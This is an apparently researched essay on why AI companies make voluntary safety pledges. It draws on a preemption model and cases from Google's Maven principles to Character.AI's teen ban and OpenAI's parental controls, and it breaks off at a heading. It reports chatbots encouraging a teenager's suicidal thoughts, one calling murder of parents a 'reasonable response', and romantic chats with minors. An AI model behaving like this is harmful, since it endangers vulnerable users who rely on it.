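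Public opinion gives AI companies some room to head off regulation with voluntary commitments. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found strong support for regulating AI. When respondents chose between hypothetical policies, those that put safety ahead of innovation had an advantage of 12 percentage points. Policies that relied on governments had an advantage of only about 3 points over those that left companies to regulate themselves. On average, people cared much more about whether a policy aimed at safety than about who ran it. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, while those in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether learning of a company's pledge reduces support for a law.

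### When companies can revise their pledges

The model assumes that voluntary restraint is binding, and in this important respect it fits AI badly. A manufacturer can bind itself by building a cleaner process into its factory, and a logging company can do so by selling an environmental group the right to decide how it cuts trees. Maxwell and colleagues say in a note that restraint would have no strategic effect if it were not binding. Consumers would presumably expect the firms to abandon it once the danger of a law had passed, and would campaign for the law anyway.

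AI companies can revise most of their commitments at will. Anthropic (2026) describes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as "voluntary". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original version contained a pause clause. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the free-rider problem from the model. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that some critics concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

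Most people probably give such a pledge some weight, but less than a binding one. Suppose the public in the toy example believes there is a 50% chance that the firms will keep their word. It will then value a pledge at half its face value, so the firms must promise twice as much. If campaigning costs 7, they must promise 6 instead of 3. If campaigning costs 4, they must promise 12, which is more than the rule would have required.

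| Cost of campaigning | Binding pledge needed | Binding pledge needed if a law can add to it | Pledge needed if believed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 (firms prefer to fight) | 18 (firms prefer to fight) |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 (firms prefer to fight) |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the firms intend to keep their promise but can't prove it. If they also see a 50% chance that they will drop it, a pledge of 12 costs them only 6 on average, and the pledge becomes attractive again. Revisable pledges therefore favour companies that promise a lot and expect to deliver only part of it, because an honest company bears the full cost of a promise that the public discounts anyway.

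A company can escape this problem if something makes its promise more believable, as California's SB 53 partly does. A large developer must comply with its published framework, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. But the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law does not hold the developer to its original promise.

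The passage of SB 53 also poses a problem for the theory. In the model, firms never volunteer restraint and then face a law anyway, since restraint that fails to prevent a law only lowers their profits. But AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and California passed SB 53 in 2025. GovAI observes that these frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. One possible reason the laws followed, suggested by Kim and colleagues' experiments, is that a voluntary measure can make regulation look more feasible.

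The companies may still have gained a milder law. Requiring each developer to follow a framework it wrote itself is less strict than setting the danger thresholds in law. This resembles another result of the model, in which a later law adds less when firms have already restrained themselves voluntarily. On this reading, the frameworks helped shape the regulation, although they did not prevent it.

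### A good bargain or ethics washing?

Maxwell and colleagues found that preemption can leave both the firms and the public better off than a law imposed on firms that had volunteered nothing. The firms must gain, or they wouldn't have volunteered. The public gains because the firms have to match what it could win by campaigning for additions to their pledge. In the toy example where a law can add to a pledge and campaigning costs 4, the public gets a pledge worth 8. If the firms had pledged nothing, the public would have won a rule worth 10, leaving it with 6 after the cost of campaigning.

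This result holds only if the pledge is binding, the public knows what it is worth, and lobbying by one side does not greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is. Even then, the outcome may not be the best one for society. Consumers are numerous and tend to leave campaigning to one another, so the laws they win are weaker than they should be, and preemption can produce even less restraint than those laws would have. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models the conflict over time and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays, which the three-stage model leaves out.

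Critics of the technology industry describe much the same strategy as "ethics washing". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines this as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulations that would require real concessions. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the new industry self-regulation, an easy option for governments unable or unwilling to legislate. He gave the example of a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the fact that the company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

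The critics and the economists largely agree on why companies commit early, but they differ on whether the public can tell what a pledge is worth. If the public in the toy example thinks a pledge is worth 6 when it is worth 2, it doesn't campaign and ends up with 2. A campaign costing 4 would have left it with 6. Outside checks make this mistake less likely, and Wagner includes independent external oversight among his six minimum criteria for a serious ethical commitment. He also asks for a clear statement of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law.

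Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, replied that the backlash had gone too far. She accepts that companies use ethics to argue for self-regulation, but objects to critics who treat moral philosophy as only a public relations tool. In her view, philosophy doesn't favour self-regulation, and people can use it to judge whether a company's ethics board or a government's law is better. She defends ethical inquiry, not company pledges, so Wagner's complaint about those pledges mostly stands.

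Exposing a weak pledge may not revive demand for a law. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) reports an experiment with 2,112 Swiss citizens on plastic packaging and car emissions. Some read about companies' voluntary measures, and others also read an accusation that the measures were greenwashing, the environmental equivalent of ethics washing. The accusation lowered people's opinion of how well self-regulation works but only modestly changed which policies they supported. In the toy example, people who stop believing a pledge go back to campaigning. Most of Kolcava's respondents did not react that way, perhaps because they already held firm views on a familiar issue. If people respond similarly to AI pledges, a company may lose little when critics expose one as empty, unless an organised group takes up the complaint.

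### What preemption predicts about AI commitments

If companies commit mainly to preempt laws, their commitments should become more frequent and more demanding as a law becomes more likely. Many should come before a bill exists, when a modest promise can still stop one. The trend may reverse once a law looks inevitable, because a company then gains little by restraining itself early. The number of commitments per year could therefore rise and then fall as the threat of a law grows.

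Preemption also implies that companies will promise no more than they need to. A company that goes well beyond anything legislators are considering probably has another motive, such as its own concern about the risks or a wish to attract customers. This is hard to test, because outsiders don't know how strict a law the company feared. The bills legislators were discussing at the time are the best available guide.

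The last prediction is that companies will weaken their commitments after a bill fails or a government loses interest in regulating, and keep them while a new law remains likely. The original model doesn't predict this, because it assumes that firms can't withdraw what they have volunteered, but the prediction follows if they can. Competition can produce the same pattern, because a company worried about its rivals has more reason to drop a burdensome promise when no law will restrain them. Shortly before Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, its chief executive and Google DeepMind's had suggested that no company could slow down alone without government involvement. Weak regulation and strong competition would both have pushed Anthropic towards that decision, so its timing alone is not enough to tell which mattered more.

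## Staff protests, leaks and press exposure

A company's own employees can press it much faster than legislators can, because laws take months or years to pass and companies can lobby against them. In the terms of Maxwell and colleagues' model, employees can organise easily because they already share mailing lists and know what the company is doing. They can also leave, which puts pressure on the company because few people know how to train the most capable AI models and the leading laboratories compete to hire them.

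In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this competition can spread safety practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and the story makes Anthropic look good. But it would explain why a company might adopt a practice that no customer or regulator had asked for.

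Managers can wait out a complaint on an internal mailing list, but after a leak to the press, customers and legislators start asking questions too. The company then needs an answer within days or weeks. It can announce a set of principles or a new committee faster than it can unwind a contract, and usually at lower cost. A useful test in each case is therefore whether the company changed the conduct that people objected to or only published something about it.

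Many staff protests don't lead to a commitment. In February 2019, Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from elected governments. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. A record of commitments leaves out such cases, so it can't show how often staff protests succeed.

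### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

On 6 March 2018, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department effort to find objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Employees had learned of the work the week before from an internal mailing list, and some were outraged. *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) reported that Google confirmed the work the same day as the article. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

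Google also told Conger and Cameron that it was continuing to develop "policies and safeguards" for its machine learning technology. Some work on rules may therefore have begun before the public knew about Maven, though a spokesperson facing awkward questions had good reason to say that work was already under way.

The staff letter became public on 4 April with more than 3,100 signatures, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). It asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy against ever building warfare technology (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). The following week Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the company was drafting ethical principles. Fortune (2018) described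 this as an attempt to dampen the unrest.

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June, 93 days after the first report and 64 days after the letter became public. By then the letter had more than 4,000 signatures and Google had reportedly agreed not to renew the Maven contract, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. The principles don't mention Maven or the protest, but 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) reports that Google's leaders had been working on them since the backlash began, so the link is "attributed".

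The document lists seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of technology that Google promised not to design or deploy. The four include weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Google said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

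The principles gave the staff much less than they had asked for, although Google did let the Maven contract lapse. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage for a human analyst arguably passes both tests, so the principles would not clearly have ruled out Maven itself. They also don't specify who would enforce them.

The principles had some effect on Google's later business. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some required government certifications, so it might not have won anyway. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

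### Nine days of an ethics council

Staff pressure also ended one of Google's commitments. On 26 March 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would discuss hard cases such as facial recognition at four meetings that year. Google said the council would supplement its internal process for applying the AI Principles. The council could advise the company but could not stop a project. No new scandal had occurred just before the announcement.

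One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April a group of employees published a petition to remove her because of her statements on transgender people and immigrants, and more than 2,000 colleagues signed it. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn. On 4 April, Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board".

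The council lasted nine days and never met. A council is more vulnerable to protest than a document, because people can object to its members' records and the members can quit. The protest was about who sat on the council, so it is weak evidence of whether a better-chosen one would have restrained Google.

### Gender Shades, an audit with a comparison group

The best test of the effect of public exposure comes from facial analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++, labels faces as male or female. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The three products had error rates of 0.8% or less on lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% on darker-skinned women.

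Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added similar software from Amazon and from Kairos, a smaller American firm. Neither company had been in the first audit.

| Company | Named in first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
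|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The three companies named in the first audit all released new versions within seven months of it. Their average error on darker-skinned women fell from 30.0% to 7.5%. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in the first audit, averaged 26.9%, close to the named companies' original average. If better methods or data had reduced errors across the industry at the same rate, Amazon and Kairos should have done better.

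Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have improved a great deal from an even worse start, or they may have been weaker at this task. The named companies also knew how the auditors would test them and may have worked hardest on the kind of photograph used in the audit, and the comparison covers only five companies. Still, it is stronger evidence than any sequence of dates, and the difference is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance.

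The companies responded by fixing a product rather than making a promise. An outsider could measure the fault with a few hundred photographs and check the repair the same way. Few safety promises are that easy to check, so the result may not carry over to a pledge to handle military contracts responsibly.

Amazon was slower to change after exposure. When the second audit appeared in January 2019, the company disputed the audit's methods, arguing that labelling a face as male or female is a different task from identifying a person. Amazon restricted police use of its facial recognition only in June 2020, when public pressure was much greater.

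### The facial-recognition moratoria of June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Three companies then restricted their facial-recognition products within four days of one another.

On 8 June, 14 days after the killing, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial-recognition software. The letter mentions Floyd's death, so the link is "named". On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its product, Rekognition, and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. On 11 June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Reporters connected the Amazon and Microsoft announcements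 to the protests.

Amazon and Microsoft acted within three days of IBM, so imitation probably explains part of the timing. Their statements also asked for a federal law, which is consistent with trying to preempt regulation, since companies that ask for a law have a better chance of shaping it. The evidence of bias was more than two years old by then, so new information about the products can't explain why all three acted in the same week.

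IBM gave up little, since facial recognition reportedly brought it no significant revenue. Its promise also left room for a £54.7 million contract, won in 2023, to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its letter because the system was not for mass surveillance. In the letter, IBM had given up "general purpose" software, and a system built for one customer is arguably not general purpose.

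Congress passed no law within the year Amazon had set, and in May 2021 the company extended the halt until further notice. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition. This doesn't by itself show a breach, because Amazon's restriction is narrow and covers only police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations. In May 2024 Microsoft extended its own policy to newer products by barring US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

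### OpenAI in May 2024

Two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced their departures on 14 and 15 May 2024. On 17 May, Leike posted that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The same day, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. The leak changed how people understood earlier departures, because former employees who had said nothing in public might have been silent because of the agreements.

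Sam Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have existed. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and that the company had spent about a month fixing its exit paperwork. On 22 May, Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI this power, some of which carried Altman's signature. On 23 May, OpenAI said it was removing the non-disparagement clauses and releasing former employees from them, except where the clauses bound both sides.

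The reply came after one day, and the release came after six days. In this case the company changed the conduct that the leak had exposed, and former employees could confirm the change in the letters they received. If Altman's account is right, the company was already fixing the problem, and the leak led it to act faster and to include people who had left years earlier.

OpenAI responded less directly to the complaint about safety. On 28 May, 11 days after Leike's post, it announced a Safety and Security Committee and said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board, but it could not block a model. Altman was one of the four directors on the committee, and the other members were OpenAI employees, so it included people whose own work was under review.

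Reporters tied the committee to the departures, but other events that fortnight could also have given OpenAI a reason to create it. On 21 May, OpenAI and 15 other companies signed safety commitments at the summit in Seoul. The same day, California's Senate passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm.

The committee began as a hurried response to bad press but later gained real powers and some legal protection. On 16 September 2024, after the committee's review, OpenAI made it a board oversight committee that could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved the committee's authority to halt releases.

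It is hard to tell how the committee uses those powers. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

### Meta's leaked chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on children, which it called errors.

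Meta had removed the passages from its rules after Reuters sent questions earlier that month. The press had changed the company's conduct before the public knew, so the lag for that first change is negative. The change was not yet a commitment because Meta declined to publish the revised rules.

On 29 August, 15 days after the report, Meta told the news site TechCrunch that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romantic topics with teenagers, and would limit which chatbot characters they could use. A spokesperson called the measures interim and acknowledged that the earlier approach had been a mistake. The leak was no longer the only pressure on Meta, because Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about harm to children. But the promise covered romantic conversations,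 the subject of the leak, and TechCrunch linked it to the leak.

The measures grew stricter over the following months. In October, Meta announced controls that would let parents block their children's private chats with AI characters. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The January announcement came shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on Meta's platforms. The trial may have influenced the company more than the report, which was by then five months old.

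### A letter, a resignation and an essay in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It warns that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that research.

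Reported signature counts differ mainly because people kept signing the letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives 1,134 on the day of publication. On 29 July the letter's site showed 1,171 at one point, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224. The total reached 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison noted it. Some news reports still used the first day's figure in September.

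The signatories were not rebelling against their employers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, thezvi reports. A copy of the first day's list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) includes Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of its 1,134 names (47%).

Companies could easily endorse the letter because, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it did not call on any of them to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The letter's reasoning was based on the free-rider problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also described. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further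 than the letter in a personal comment, saying laboratories should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Coxon signed the July letter while working at Anthropic. In September he resigned and wrote in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He urged other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* dates the post to late Tuesday, 8 September, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives Monday.

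Several of his former colleagues backed him publicly, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The post passed 100 million views within days, about 16 times as many as Leike's. Lichtenberg doubts that the argument was any better than in earlier resignations, and points to the public's growing hostility to data centres to explain the post's reach. If he is right, how much pressure a resignation puts on a company depends heavily on its timing.

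On 12 September, four or five days after Coxon's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) noted how soon it followed the resignation. The essay doesn't mention Coxon. It attributes Amodei's change of view to the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI and to the Hugging Face incident.

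Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic had also raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, before both the letter and the resignation, so the resignation can't have prompted the idea. It might explain why the essay appeared that Saturday, or why it contained a firm promise, but the only evidence for this is the timing. The essay links to the July letter and uses a phrase from it to describe its own goal, but doesn't give the letter as a reason.

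Most of the essay is advocacy. Anthropic committed only to the first of the essay's three steps, giving embedded evaluators lasting access to the company. Amodei published a second essay on the subject on 30 November, which again mixed promises with proposals.

| Statement | What a company promised | What it only advocated |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | Nothing | US support for international tools to slow automated AI research |
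| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | The same at every frontier company; common standards and limits on speed among democratic countries; coordination with authoritarian governments |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | A 14-day wait, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A law covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits and pacing |

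Anthropic began to carry out the September promise in October, when it agreed to an independent assessment by METR. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

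The waiting period is easier to measure, but it is a small promise. Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer wholly inadequate. The waiting period applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which leaves the company room to decide which models count.

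In the second essay, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a bigger sacrifice than a promise about evaluators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The delay also had no obvious link to the staff unrest of September.

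### Record table

The table leaves out the product fixes that followed *Gender Shades* because they were not promises. If a commitment had more than one plausible trigger, the table lists the staff, leak or press event.

| Trigger and date | Commitment and date | Lag | Link grade | What was promised | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on Google's Maven work, 6 March 2018 | Google's AI Principles, 7 June 2018 | 93 days | Attributed | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Weapons pledge removed in February 2025 |
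| None visible | Google's external ethics council, 26 March 2019 | – | None | Outside advice at four meetings in 2019 | Dissolved on 4 April 2019 |
| Murder of George Floyd, 25 May 2020 | IBM's letter to Congress, 8 June 2020 | 14 days | Named | No general-purpose facial-recognition software | British face-matching contract in 2023, which IBM called consistent |
| Murder of George Floyd, 25 May 2020 | Amazon's moratorium, 10 June 2020 | 16 days | Attributed | No police use of Rekognition for one year | Extended in May 2021 with no end date |
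| Murder of George Floyd, 25 May 2020 | Microsoft's moratorium, 11 June 2020 | 17 days | Attributed | No sales to US police before a national law | Extended to Azure OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Leak of OpenAI's exit agreements, 17 May 2024 | Altman's reply, 18 May 2024; release of former staff, 23 May | 1 day; 6 days | Named | No loss of vested equity; no general ban on criticism | Former staff released in 2024 |
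| Leike's public criticism of OpenAI, 17 May 2024 | Safety and Security Committee, 28 May 2024 | 11 days | Attributed | A 90-day review and advice to the board | Power to delay releases since September 2024, preserved in October 2025 |
| Leak of Meta's chatbot rules, 14 August 2025 | Interim rules for teenagers, 29 August 2025 | 15 days | Attributed | No chats with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or inappropriate romance | Followed by a suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters, announced in January 2026 |
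| Coxon's resignation, 7 or 8 September 2026 | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, 12 September 2026 | 4 or 5 days | Timing only | Lasting, employee-like access for outside evaluators | Under way since October 2026 |

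## Injured users, lawsuits and product scandals

People harmed by a product can sue its maker. A lawsuit can cost the company damages and force it to hand over internal documents. The complaint is usually public and may quote the victim's conversations with a chatbot, so reporters can cover the case the day it is filed. Regulators and legislators then open their own inquiries. Sometimes the news coverage comes first, as it did with the sexualised images that users made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

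The obvious response for a company sued over an injury is to change the product, because every further injury could bring another suit. American law makes this fairly safe, since Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a later safety fix to prove that the original product was defective. In many states, a plaintiff who blames a product's design must also describe a safer design that the company could have used. The complaint therefore lists missing controls, such as age checks or warnings, which the company can add one at a time.

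A safety framework would do little for a company in that position, because it wouldn't fix the fault described in the complaint, and its broad promises would give future plaintiffs more statements to call misleading. Frameworks also address much larger harms. The death of one teenager is far below the threshold in California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

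### Character.AI: two triggers for one ban

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued the company and its founders, and Common Sense Media (2024), a children's advocacy group, issued a statement about the suit on 23 October 2024. Character.AI introduced new safety measures the day Garcia filed, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. They included a pop-up that directed users who wrote about self-harm to a suicide prevention line, and changes meant to keep minors away from sexual content.

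Character.AI's blog post about the measures doesn't mention Setzer's death. But TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the company linked to the blog post from a post on X offering condolences to his family, so the link grade is "named". Character.AI must have started work on the features before the lawsuit became public. Outsiders can't tell whether Setzer's death prompted that work or the lawsuit only determined the date of the announcement.

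Two Texas families sued Character.AI on 9 December 2024. CBS News reported that they alleged a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that murdering his parents was a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time, and that they asked a judge to shut the platform down until the company had dealt with the dangers. Three days later the company announced more protections for teenagers, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), including a separate model for under-18s. Character.AI said it had been developing the model for about a month. If so, the work began after Garcia's suit and before the Texas one.

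An outside test suggests these measures didn't work well. In September 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, reported that adult researchers using accounts registered to children had recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of chat, or about one every four and a half minutes. Both groups were campaigning for stricter rules, and they chose which chatbots to test.

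Character.AI went much further on 29 October 2025, when it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November and limit their time until then. Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) and Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025) both attributed the ban to pressure from lawmakers and to the lawsuits. Senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement, and Garcia's suit had been public for 371 days.

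The lags alone suggest that the bill prompted the ban, but a company is unlikely to decide overnight to take its main feature away from a whole age group. Character.AI also had earlier warning that a law was likely, since Garcia had testified at a Senate hearing on chatbots six weeks before. The content of the ban doesn't show whether the lawsuits or the bill prompted it, because both concerned the same conduct.

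Comparing companies provides a little evidence about the cause. The bill would also have applied to other developers' companion chatbots, yet the larger developers did not announce a similar ban that week. Character.AI stood out for the number of families suing it, which favours the lawsuits as the cause of its ban. But the bill also threatened Character.AI more than most, because companion chatbots are its whole business. The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. The best-supported reading is that the lawsuits created the pressure over a year and the prospect of a law affected the timing, though the bill itself is rated "timing only".

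Garcia called the company's age verification "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. No outside group seems to have published a test of how many teenagers get past the checks. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the ban in its guide to the app, which confirms that the rule exists but not that it works. The ban may also have done some harm. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a bioethics professor's warning that teenagers who suddenly lost their chatbots might be at risk of self-harm.

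In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others. Character.AI does not appear to have reopened the chats to minors since.

### OpenAI and the Raine suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it would soon introduce parental controls. On 2 September it promised to release them within a month, and it launched them on 29 September, 34 days after the suit.

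OpenAI also announced on 16 September that it would build a system to predict users' ages. If the system isn't confident that someone is an adult, ChatGPT defaults to a version for teenagers (Waters, 2025, *OpenAI Developing Teen Version of ChatGPT with Parental Controls*). Parents can link their accounts to their children's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and get an alert if the system detects acute distress. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) admitted that these three aims conflict. Adults may have to prove their age (Edwards, 2025, *ChatGPT may soon require ID verification from adults, CEO says*), which burdens customers the complaint wasn't about.

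Pressure also came from senators and regulators in the same weeks. Meta's leaked chatbot rules had angered senators shortly before the Raines sued. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. OpenAI published its age-prediction plan on 16 September, the same day Adam's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee.

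The federal inquiry and the hearing could each have influenced OpenAI's age-prediction plan, but they can't have prompted its promise of parental controls, which came before both. *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) mentions two weeks of expanded conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers, and the company may well have chosen the date with the hearing in mind. Vaishnavi J (2025) noted in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* that by the end of the month OpenAI had published three posts on teenagers in two weeks.

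The parental controls were easy to bypass. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, reported in early October that he had done it in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Age prediction could fix this because it works even if a parent hasn't linked the child's account, but OpenAI didn't begin rolling it out widely until January 2026.

OpenAI has not visibly loosened ChatGPT's settings for teenagers, but in October 2025 Altman said it would relax the restrictions for most adults. He said the company had imposed them out of concern for users' mental health. About three weeks later, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and delusions, and most of the lawsuits concerned adults.

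The controls didn't end the litigation over children. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The company is thus using its 2025 product safeguards to defend itself against a case that rests partly on its public assurances about safety.

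### Grok's posts and xAI's framework

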